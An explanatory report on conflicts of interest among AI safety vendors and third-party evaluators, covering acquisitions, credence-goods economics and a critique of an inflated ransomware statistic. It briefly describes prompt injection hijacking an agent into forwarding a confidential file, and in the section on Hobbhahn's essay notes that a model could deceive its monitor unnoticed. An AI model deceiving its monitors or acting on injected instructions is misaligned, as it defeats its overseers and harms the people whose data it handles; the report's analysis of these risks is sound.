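# Conflicts of interest in the market for AI safety tools and third-party evaluation

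## What is sold as AI safety, and who pays for it

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can buy protection against its failures from vendors, which sell filters, attack tools, monitoring software and related services. They can also hire outside evaluators and auditors to examine an AI model, or the company behind it, and report on how serious its failures might be. Both groups supply much of what buyers, journalists and legislators hear about the dangers of AI, and their income depends on how serious those dangers seem. That does not make them wrong, and often nobody else has looked, but readers need to know who pays whom before deciding how far to trust a claim.

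### The products and the services

A guardrail is a classifier or filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what it flags. Lakera, a start-up that the security company Check Point agreed to buy in 2025, makes guardrails for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and for agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own). These guardrails look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules, and for prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that somebody has hidden in a web page or e-mail.

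Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The start-up Dreadnode sells an automated version. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent, ranks the weaknesses by severity and matches them to common security standards. Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of failure or misuse. Fiddler, which the security company CrowdStrike is buying together with Dreadnode, traces the decisions of a customer's agents, flags made-up answers and drifting behaviour, and keeps records that an auditor can use later.

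Customers who buy certification get a document instead of software. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lists what a company should have in place to manage its AI systems. A certifier inspects the company and grants the certificate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate concerns how the company is run and does not show that a particular model is safe.

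The usual customers for guardrails, red-teaming software and monitoring are businesses that deploy AI but don't build it. When OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of the red-teaming start-up Promptfoo, it said that over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used Promptfoo.

AI developers most often arrange their own third-party evaluations, in which an outside organisation assesses a developer or its AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. Faculty's staff will be embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company with access to its internal models and records. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*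 (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this evaluation capacity over five years, and conceded that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

Outside assessors described as "independent" can do quite different work for a developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the leading developers, describes three functions. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work by repeating tests or reviewing the method. It may apply its own methods to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. Or it may add expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims. A statement that outside experts "tested" a model could refer to any of the three. In the Forum's account, developers also decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them.

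An audit, strictly speaking, is a third-party check of claims or practices against a stated standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to publish a safety framework and "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. A developer that retains its own auditor usually chooses and pays it, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds to the demand for outside auditors. But Krywko reported that same month, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so much of what firms sell as audits is evaluation in the looser sense.

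### Why a conflict of interest is not misconduct

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which addresses doctors' and researchers' ties to drug companies, defines a conflict as circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as income, might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate account of the system. The secondary interests include the fee, the next contract and continued access to unreleased models.

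Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. The committee was explicit that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person. Most secondary interests, such as earning a living, are legitimate. The committee singled out money because it is easier to measure, and therefore to regulate, than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

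The committee gave two replies to professionals who object that they should be judged by their work and not their finances. First, outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. Second, the people who rely on a judgment often cannot check it, or can check it only after the harm has occurred. The second reply applies fairly strongly to AI, where a reader of test results for an unreleased model cannot rerun the tests. The committee also cited evidence that small gifts can affect decisions and that people can be influenced without noticing. An evaluator's sincere report that the fee made no difference is therefore only weak evidence that it did not.

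The term "conflict of interest" is useless if it covers every belief and ambition. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offered some rules of thumb for distinguishing conflicts from other interests. A person can in principle eliminate a conflict by selling shares or declining a fee, but can't eliminate their training or convictions. A conflict can also affect far more than one person, as when a sponsor shapes a whole field of research. Finally, conflicts bias results in a consistent direction. In studies of industry-funded research on drugs, tobacco, food and chemicals, results tend to favor the sponsor's product even after accounting for other biases in method.

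The rule about direction is perhaps less clear-cut than Bero and Grundy suggest, since a researcher convinced that AI is dangerous will presumably also err in a predictable direction. But it holds up well for money, and is useful here because knowing who pays often makes it possible to predict which way an error would run.

### Two opposite incentives

A vendor gains when a danger looks large and its own product looks effective. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched a new version of its AI security platform with the statement that 78% of organisations are transforming themselves with AI while "only a staggering 6%" have the guardrails to do so securely. The company was selling the platform as a way to provide those guardrails. The figure may be right, but the company had a commercial reason to find and publish it whether or not it was accurate.

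Vendors benefit from alarm only up to a point, however, because customers who stopped using AI altogether would not need guardrails. The most useful danger for a vendor is one that is serious but treatable, preferably by software. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made the commercial logic plain when he introduced a switch for stopping agents. He argued that the surer a company is that it can stop any agent, "the more agents it can ...".

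An evaluator paid by a developer has an incentive to keep that developer satisfied, because a satisfied developer is more likely to hire it and grant it access again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party assessment as voluntary, with few developers taking part. An evaluator with only a handful of possible clients has much more to lose by annoying one than a firm with thousands of business customers does. Evaluators also have some incentive to be rigorous, since a developer that pays for credibility gets none from an assessor known for never finding problems. But that incentive depends on outsiders being able to tell a careful assessment from a lenient one.

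How much credence a safety claim deserves therefore depends partly on who makes it. We would expect a firm selling guardrails to say that a model is easy to break, and a firm working for the developer to say that it held up well. Both claims still have some value. But a claim deserves more credence when it goes against the interest of the firm making it, as when an evaluator publishes a serious fault in its client's model or a vendor reports how often its own filter misses.

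Some firms sell both testing and protection for AI systems. CalypsoAI red-teams AI systems and also protects them, according to its investor Paladin Capital Group in *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*. Virtue AI sells testing together with protection for systems in use, and Apollo Research and Goodfire also combine roles. A firm that sells both services does best if a customer's system fails the test before the customer buys protection and passes it afterwards, and the firm runs both tests.

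AI developers also sell safety tools. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, the platform on which it sells AI agents to companies. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a product that monitors business customers' use for signs of misuse without retaining their data. Such a developer has a commercial reason to make its safeguard look good, and an even stronger reason to make the underlying model look safe enough to buy. These incentives would probably make its tests better at finding faults that customers can fix on the platform than faults that would make them leave it.

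### The market in 2026

The most detailed count of vendors is the *AI Security Startups Map* by Prompt Security, which is itself a vendor. It lists 466 companies in 29 countries, with about $14.9 billion in disclosed funding. Three-quarters are American or Israeli, and 58% were founded between 2023 and 2025. The largest of its 14 categories is observability and governance, which includes monitoring, with 304 firms; guardrails and other runtime protection have 237. A firm can appear in several categories, based on its own claims. The map also counts 148 older security companies that moved into the field, and it mainly covers leaks, intrusions and hijacked agents, so it is a generous measure of "AI safety". Investors continue to fund the field. HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems in use, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime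 Security*).

Larger companies have been buying these start-ups quickly. Prompt Security counts four acquisitions in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026. The table lists the main ones.

| Announced or reported | Buyer | Start-up | Main business | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing of AI models | About $500 million |
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security of models and applications | $650 million |
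| 29 May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Finding AI-related exposure | About $105 million |
| 24 June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Security of agents | No figure |
| 5 August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring staff use of AI | About $250 million |
| 3 September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | AI governance | $300–350 million |
| 11 September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Red-teaming and protection | $180 million |
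| 16 September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300 million |
| 16 September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Monitoring staff use of AI | $260 million |
| 3 November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Red-teaming | No figure |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Red-teaming | No figure |
| 5 August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance | No figure |
| 19 August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | Testing and protection | No figure |
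| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Protecting data during processing | No figure |
| 2 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Monitoring | $400 million |
| 2 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red-teaming | $95 million |

The prices up to 2025 come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and several are estimates. Most of the 2025 dates come from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*. The 2026 dates of the Anaconda and Fortinet deals come from SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026), and the date of the Opaque deal comes from Kovacs's *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (2026). CrowdStrike did not disclose what it paid in November 2026; Otto took the two figures from the Wall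 Street Journal.

Forrester, a research firm that advises security executives, thinks the buyers wanted talent and speed, and above all did not want to be the only large vendor "without an AI security story". These acquisitions matter to readers of safety claims because they keep putting testing firms under the ownership of companies that sell protection. Lakera, for example, published as a start-up in early 2025 and as a division of Check Point in 2026. Prompt Security's map of the market also has an owner with a stake in that market, since SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security in August 2025.

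Evaluators are far fewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small group of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside government bodies such as the American CAISI and the British AISI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. It traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everybody else, or a little over two per card.

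The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and they sometimes receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes largely from a few philanthropies, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Philanthropic funding removes the need to please a developer, but evaluators whose donors worry about AI risk have an incentive to find it.

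Developers have good reason to test their own systems, since they know them best, but internal testing leaves gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

The funding study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its count of ties between developers and evaluators is best read as a minimum. The 68% could be too high or too low, because developers write the system cards and decide which tests to mention. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI benchmarks, is fairly open about its paid work, but its published list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI and evaluating models for Google DeepMind.

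## Why the seller of a remedy may misdescribe the risk

A company worried about its chatbot will often ask a vendor what is wrong with it, and the vendor will often also sell the fix. Mechanics and dentists are in the same position. Economists call what they sell a credence good, meaning a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a typical example. If a mechanic replaces the engine and the car runs again, the owner doesn't know whether a small adjustment would have fixed it.

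In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways in which a better-informed seller can exploit a buyer. Overtreatment means supplying a large remedy when a small one would do. Undertreatment means supplying a remedy too small to solve the problem. Overcharging means supplying the small remedy and billing for the large one. A car owner will notice undertreatment because the car still won't start, but buyers of AI safety products often can't detect it, because a vulnerable chatbot behaves just like a protected one until somebody attacks it.

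### A filter that earns 80 and a design change that earns 20

Suppose a bank's chatbot can read account records, and the bank fears that outsiders could trick the chatbot into revealing them. Half of such banks need a filter, because their chatbots can't do their job without the records. The other half need only a design change that removes the chatbot's access to the records. One vendor sells both remedies. It sells the filter for 200 and spends 120 to supply it, earning 80. It sells the design change for 60 and spends 40, earning 20. The vendor can tell which remedy a bank needs, but the bank can't.

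If the filter works for every bank, including those that could do without it, the vendor recommends it every time, because an honest recommendation to a bank that needs the design change would cost the vendor 60. Every bank pays 200 and no records leak. Half of the banks have bought something they didn't need, but none has grounds for complaint, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that its customers are safe.

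The vendor is tempted to give the wrong advice because its margins on the two remedies differ. If it earned 50 on each, it would have nothing to gain by doing so. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that under certain conditions a market reaches equal margins without a regulator. When the margins differ, a bank that knows the vendor's costs can work out that the vendor will sell it the filter whatever the diagnosis, so the bank treats the offer as a flat price of 200. The vendor does better to charge 240 for the filter and 160 for the design change, which earns it 120 either way. If banks can see that the vendor then has no reason to lie, they still pay 200 on average, and the vendor makes 120 per customer instead of 80 because it no longer supplies filters to banks that don't need them.

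The proof requires buyers to know what each remedy costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". It is probably even stronger for AI products. Another copy of a filter costs a software firm very little, while a redesign takes up engineers' time, and customers see at most the list prices. The proof also assumes that buyers are alike and can verify which remedy they received. If buyers differ and a single seller can offer them different terms, the model predicts that the seller will diagnose some buyers' problems honestly and sell the rest a large remedy without a diagnosis.

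Liability helps in a different case, where the filter does not cure the design fault and a bank with the wrong remedy stays exposed. The vendor still gains 60 by recommending the filter, and will stop only if it expects to pay more than 60 in compensation. If the bank can discover and prove one such failure in four, the compensation has to exceed 240. Refunding the full price of 200 would not be enough, since a one-in-four chance of paying it costs the vendor only 50 on average. If the filter works but the bank didn't need it, liability has no effect because nothing has failed.

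Separating diagnosis from sales removes this conflict. An adviser who charges a flat fee, sells neither remedy and takes no commission from the filter's maker has no financial reason to prefer one remedy over the other. Some countries keep doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe for the same reason. The drawback is that the bank must pay for two firms to learn how its chatbot works. Darby and Karni made a similar point about car repair and surgery, noting that it is easier to repair a transmission or a belly while it is already open.

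Asking a second vendor does the bank little good if that vendor earns the same margins, since it will recommend the filter too. The risk of losing customers can still keep the first vendor honest, but only if customers leave often. The vendor earns a certain 20 by recommending the design change. If it recommends the filter, it earns 80 if the bank accepts and nothing if the bank leaves. On average, the vendor therefore earns more by being honest only if more than three in four banks would refuse the filter.

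Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested such predictions in a laboratory with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. In the simplest version of the market, sellers gave an insufficient treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the full one. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received should have led sellers to post equal margins on both treatments, but they did so in only about 4% of cases, and the undertreatment rate was 60%. Making sellers liable for insufficient treatment raised the gains from trade from less than a fifth of the possible total to more than four-fifths. For buyers of AI safety products, this suggests that a contract with real liability is worth more than an itemised bill.

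The same experiment also gives a reason not to assume that every seller will cheat. Even with no liability and no verification, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though they would have earned more by cheating.

### What happened in repair shops and dental practices

Field experiments have tested the theory on real sellers who did not know they were being observed. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took identical computers to 61 randomly selected repair shops in Austria. Each computer's only fault was a destroyed memory module, which normally takes no more than half an hour to fix. Some customers said only that they needed a receipt, while the others said they needed one because their insurance would cover the bill.

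Mentioning insurance raised the average price from €70.17 to €128.68, according to the University of Cologne's account of the study, *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). In five cases, shops with an "insured" customer carried out unnecessary repairs, and those bills averaged €200.58. Among the 27 shops that put hours on the invoice, the average working time was 33 minutes for customers paying their own bill and 61 minutes for the insured, which explained about 70% of the difference in price. The researchers then asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more. Most chose the answer that customers care less about cost when somebody else is paying.

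A company that buys AI protection because a regulator, insurer or large client insists on it may send a vendor much the same message. No experiment has tested this with AI vendors, but a buyer loses nothing by asking what is wrong before mentioning the budget or who wants the problem fixed.

The computer experiment measured bills, but Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, examined diagnoses, which are closer to a vendor's description of a risk. They sent one test patient, with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. The patient had slight decay confined to the enamel, which should not be filled according to both the Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended a filling anyway. Those dentists proposed between one and six fillings, across 13 different teeth, at an average estimated cost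 of 535 Swiss francs.

Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with shorter waits for an appointment were more likely to recommend unneeded work. Each additional day's wait was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of such a recommendation. Neither the number of dentists nearby nor a practice's price level made a significant difference. The researchers did not assign waiting times at random, so busy dentists may differ from idle ones in other ways. But the finding fits the idea that any profitable job looks attractive to someone with nothing else to do. That would suggest asking how badly a vendor needs a sale, as well as how much it earns from it.

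The spread of recommended fillings across 13 teeth is harder to interpret. A dentist who only wanted to sell a filling could have pointed to the tooth with visible decay. Some of these dentists may have misread the X-ray, or may sincerely favour early treatment. The experiment measured how often dentists gave wrong advice, but it couldn't determine how often they knew the advice was wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the dentists recommended no filling, even though one would have earned them money.

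Mentioning a second opinion did not help customers in two field experiments. In half of the dental visits, the patient mentioned having sent the X-ray to an online service for another diagnosis, and this had no significant effect. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) had customers take broken computers to 103 German repair shops. Some of the customers said that another shop had already found a hardware problem. The shops repaired 74% of the computers with the remark and 76% without it, but the average price rose from €189 without the remark to €228 with it.

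Bindra and colleagues offer two explanations. A customer on a second visit may seem likely to accept whatever they are offered, and one who repeats a wrong diagnosis may seem easy to mislead. Neither experiment tested what a buyer gains by getting two opinions and comparing them without telling the sellers. *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, an earlier laboratory experiment, found that second opinions did reduce overtreatment. It is probably sensible for a buyer to get a second opinion without telling the second firm about the first.

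### How honest firms can still mislead

About a quarter of the German shops failed to fix the computer, which Bindra and colleagues put down to lack of skill. Incompetence matters for AI too, where a vendor may not know whether a filter will be enough. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) added sellers who may not know what the buyer needs to the standard model and tested it in a laboratory. Uncertainty about the diagnosis reduced both trade and the share of buyers who got the right service.

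A seller can give a distorted picture of risk without lying or making a mistake. A firm that makes a detector for prompt injection collects data on prompt injection, hires people who understand it and hears about it from customers, so its reports on AI threats will mostly be about prompt injection. A collection of such reports will leave out the risks that nobody was paid to write about, and a reader who treats it as a survey of AI risk will get a poor idea of which risks are common.

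The best evidence that sellers misdescribe risks comes from cybersecurity, where firms publish free reports on hacking campaigns. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They examined how often the commercial reports covered attacks on civil society, such as journalists, activists and charities. These groups are attractive targets for repressive governments and can seldom afford expensive protection.

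Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 had it as their main subject. Eight reports tracked commercial spyware, which governments can buy to get into a dissident's phone, and two of those mentioned civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that public reports are mainly marketing for paid intelligence and protection. A report is more likely to appear if the attack used a novel technique, hit a prominent victim or came from a famous adversary, so an attack that catches an activist with an ordinary fake login page is less likely to be reported.

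The 13% alone does not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. If the true share were a tenth, the firms would be over-reporting it. For APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, the reporting can be compared with data on the group's targets. Citizen Lab, a university research group that studies attacks on civil society, found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in a campaign linked to APT28, just behind governments at 24%. SecureWorks, a commercial firm, put the figure at 36% for a campaign in 2016. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society at all, and two made it a priority. A reader of those reports would have thought that APT28 targeted civil society only occasionally.

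Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab, so he too has a stake in its conclusion. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres favour civil society in their own reporting, and that they cannot tell from a count of reports why firms leave some attacks out. Firms may miss attacks on charities partly because they detect attacks through software on their customers' machines, and charities are rarely customers. That would produce the same gap even if no one decided to leave those attacks out.

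### Which AI risks suit a product

Software protection works best when a program can detect the harm in a single message or action and block it without halting the customer's business. Jailbreaks, leaked passwords and many prompt injections fit this description. Other harms show up only over many decisions, over months of use, or outside the system. The table sorts some examples and describes what a filter or dashboard can plausibly do, though a good product may do better in a particular case.

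| Risk | What a filter or dashboard can do | What else may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| A web page hijacks an agent | Block many known attacks | Give the agent less access |
| A hiring model rates one group lower | Reveal the gap, if the customer records the right data | Redesign the model or stop using it |
| Users become dependent on a companion chatbot | Flag alarming conversations | Change features that encourage dependence |
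| A model gives unreliable medical advice | Catch some of the errors | Don't deploy it for that purpose |
| An employer uses AI to replace or closely watch staff | Very little, and a dashboard may be the means of watching | Collective bargaining and labour law |
| A developer trains a model on work without permission | Block some copied passages | Licences and the courts |

The remedies in the last column seldom bring a vendor recurring income, and some cause it to lose a customer, so vendors have little reason to suggest them.

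The way a failure is described can settle the choice of remedy before anyone has discussed it. Suppose an AI agent reads a malicious e-mail and forwards a confidential file. One could say "a prompt injection got past our defences" or "we let a program that reads strangers' e-mail send out confidential files." Both descriptions are true, but the first suggests a better filter and the second suggests a design change. A filter vendor will naturally offer the first. The customer may well need the filter, but should hear both descriptions before buying.

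No study comparable to the cyber one has counted what AI safety vendors leave out. The nearest is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The developers' safety research focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the developers' generative AI papers covered areas where deployed AI can do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

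The universities' figure was only slightly higher, at 6%. Academics sell no models and have nearly the same gap, so commercial incentives can hardly explain most of it. Access to data may explain part of it, since only the companies can see how people use their systems. The contrast between universities and companies was sharper on some topics. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 academic papers on misinformation and eight corporate ones, though universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some work.

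Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database. At least until early 2025, then, a buyer who wanted to know how filters perform in use would have found little from the leading institutions they studied to compare with the vendors' own accounts. The study doesn't show that vendors neglect any particular risk, because it includes no safety vendors, whose incentives differ from those of developers.

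### The case for listening to vendors

Vendors often see attacks first because their products run inside thousands of companies, where academics have no access, and customers call them when something goes wrong. Maschmeyer and colleagues criticize commercial reports but describe them as by far the largest source of public data on cyber conflict and often the only one. Most public evidence about Stuxnet, the first malicious program known to have caused physical damage, came from security firms. Even APT28's spying on journalists appeared in the first commercial report on the group, published by FireEye in 2014. A reader who ignored vendors' reports would know much less about hacking, and probably about attacks on AI systems too.

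Reputation also restrains sellers, but only partly. In a study of car repair, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they cared little about reputation or were in financial trouble. In the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues, letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds cut overcharging from 88% to 62% where buyers had no other protection, but undertreatment stayed about the same. In another laboratory study, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013), sellers committed more fraud when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though they could build a reputation.

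These results are about what one would expect, since a vendor's reputation suffers only for what customers find out. A guardrail vendor will suffer if its filter lets through an embarrassing leak, but a customer who buys an unnecessary filter and doesn't know it was unnecessary will be satisfied and recommend the vendor.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that some products can earn a profit and also reduce the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. His candidates include tools for evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring, and methods for understanding what happens inside a model. He thinks selling these to ordinary companies would bring in data about real failures, which a laboratory can't easily get, and enough capital to run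 automated safety research on a large scale.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that what a firm learns from today's systems will remain useful for much more capable ones, which Hobbhahn expects because he thinks AGI will come from some version of current methods. The second is that solutions to problems many customers have will also help with the rarer dangers that worry safety researchers. For example, a company buys access controls to keep out intruders and dishonest staff, and the same controls would limit an AI model that was working against its owner. If both assumptions hold, each improvement made for a customer also improves safety. Hobbhahn accepts that if they don't, commercial safety work is worse than useless, because it draws people away from more important problems.

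He argues that profit-seeking firms won't build everything needed without help from people worried about AGI, because markets tend to react to harm after it happens. Someone has to prepare for a catastrophic risk before customers ask. He thinks that takes founders who understand the risk and would resist easier money.

Hobbhahn worries most that a firm will get "pulled sideways". It starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, finds that they will pay more for capability tests or environments for training models, and ends up selling those instead. He writes that somebody can argue for nearly every such step that the extra income will help safety in the long run, and that it is hard to tell when the argument is true. He thinks theoretical research and most AI governance work are poor fits for a business. He considers monitoring the most promising product, but adds that this has not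 yet been confirmed in practice.

Apollo sells monitoring for AI coding agents and published the essay when it announced that it was becoming a company, so Hobbhahn was defending his own business plan. His admissions therefore deserve more weight than his optimism. The economics of credence goods suggests that his argument is strongest for failures customers notice, such as a deleted database or leaked file, because their complaints will help the vendor improve the monitor. Customers won't notice when a model successfully deceives its monitor, so the vendor will get almost no feedback from the market on that problem and will have to rely on its own testing.

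### Questions to ask about a risk description

A buyer can use most of this without knowing whether a vendor is honest. The questions below apply to a sales pitch, a threat report or a consultant's assessment.

- **What other remedies did you consider, and what would you earn from each?** A vendor may refuse to disclose its margins, but it can say whether it sells the alternatives and what they would cost the buyer.
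- **What would you have had to find to tell us not to buy?** A seller with a real diagnostic procedure can answer this, and can perhaps describe a customer it turned away.
- **Can you describe the same problem without mentioning your product's category?** "Prompt injection" may turn out to mean that an agent has access it doesn't need.
- **Which harms could your tools not have detected?** If the report is silent about those harms, the silence is not evidence that they are rare.
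- **Whose losses did you count?** A description built from customers' incidents may leave out job applicants, patients, employees and others who never buy security software.
- **If your remedy proves insufficient, how would we find out, and what would you owe us?** A refund may be too small to change the seller's advice, particularly if most failures stay hidden.
- **What does someone who sells neither remedy think?** Ask them before telling them what the vendor said.

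## Checking a vendor's claim that a danger is large

Those questions work when the vendor is there to answer them. An alarming figure in a headline is harder to question because it has usually passed through a press release and a few news stories, often losing its definition along the way. Since sellers of protection have a reason to overstate danger, a figure is worth an hour of checking before anyone repeats it or budgets for it. The following steps require more patience than technical knowledge.

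1. Find the document in which the figure first appeared and read the sentences around it.
2. Find out who paid for the work, who employs the authors and what else they do for the company. The document may leave some of this out, so look at the company's website as well.
3. Work out what the researchers counted. Write the figure as a fraction and describe the top and bottom numbers in words.
4. Look for the comparison. A high failure rate means something different if every rival product fails almost as often.
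5. Look for somebody without a product to sell who did the work again and got a similar result. Ten articles that repeat a figure still amount to one source.

### Did AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for its return. In September 2025, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* reported that AI had powered 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* reported the same figure. Both credited MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

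*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, is the original document and contains two versions of the claim. The summary reads "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Further in, 80.83% is the share of attacks "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which is a much weaker claim. A gang that once used a chatbot to polish an e-mail would fit that description, and all of its attacks would count.

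Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and added up all of those groups' attacks. The total was 2,272, including 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub and 314 by Akira. The paper describes no check of whether AI played a part in any particular attack.

The evidence for the labels is thin too. The paper cites a reference for each one, but only two of the eight references mention AI in their titles. The Akira reference is a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is weak evidence that its 2024 attacks used AI. The FunkSec reference is a report by the security company Check Point on an allegedly AI-powered group, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks, or under 3% of the total. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

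The fraction's denominator, 2,811, exactly equals the total number of 2024 attacks by the ten leading "AI associated" groups listed in a later table. A reader would take it to be all the ransomware attacks that the researchers could find. Eight of the ten groups are the ones already labelled as AI users. The other two, Play and Medusa, had 340 and 199 attacks.

So the 80.83% appears to be the share of ten groups' attacks that eight of those groups carried out. The calculation leaves out attacks by anyone else, and it would give the same figure if no criminal had ever used AI. Since the table's title describes all ten groups as associated with AI, the same reasoning could have produced 100%.

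The paper also gives no comparison that supports its claim of a "dramatic surge" in attacks. Its own table lists 2,262 attacks by the eight groups in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, an increase of ten.

The title page shows that two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as its co-founder. It does not show that Michael Siegel, the lead author and a director of the MIT research group, also had a role there. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists him as a member. The timeline on the company's *About Us* page dates the start of its joint research with MIT to 2018, and the company has advertised its platform as using algorithms "co-developed with MIT", for example in the press release *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors*. The paper's section on what defenders should do recommends automated measurement of cyber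 risk, which Safe Security sells, and cites the company's blog in support.

Companies pay for most of the research by the MIT group, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan. According to its *Join Us* page, members contribute $45,000 a year, and advisory members, which can also take part in research projects, contribute $120,000. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration behind the ransomware paper. This funding made the MIT name on the paper weaker evidence of independence than most readers would have supposed, though it doesn't show that anyone distorted the figures.

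The figure circulated for about half a year before security researchers publicly criticized it. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups himself, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed at the title and harder at the methodology. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". TechRadar had repeated the 80% figure without criticism earlier in the year.

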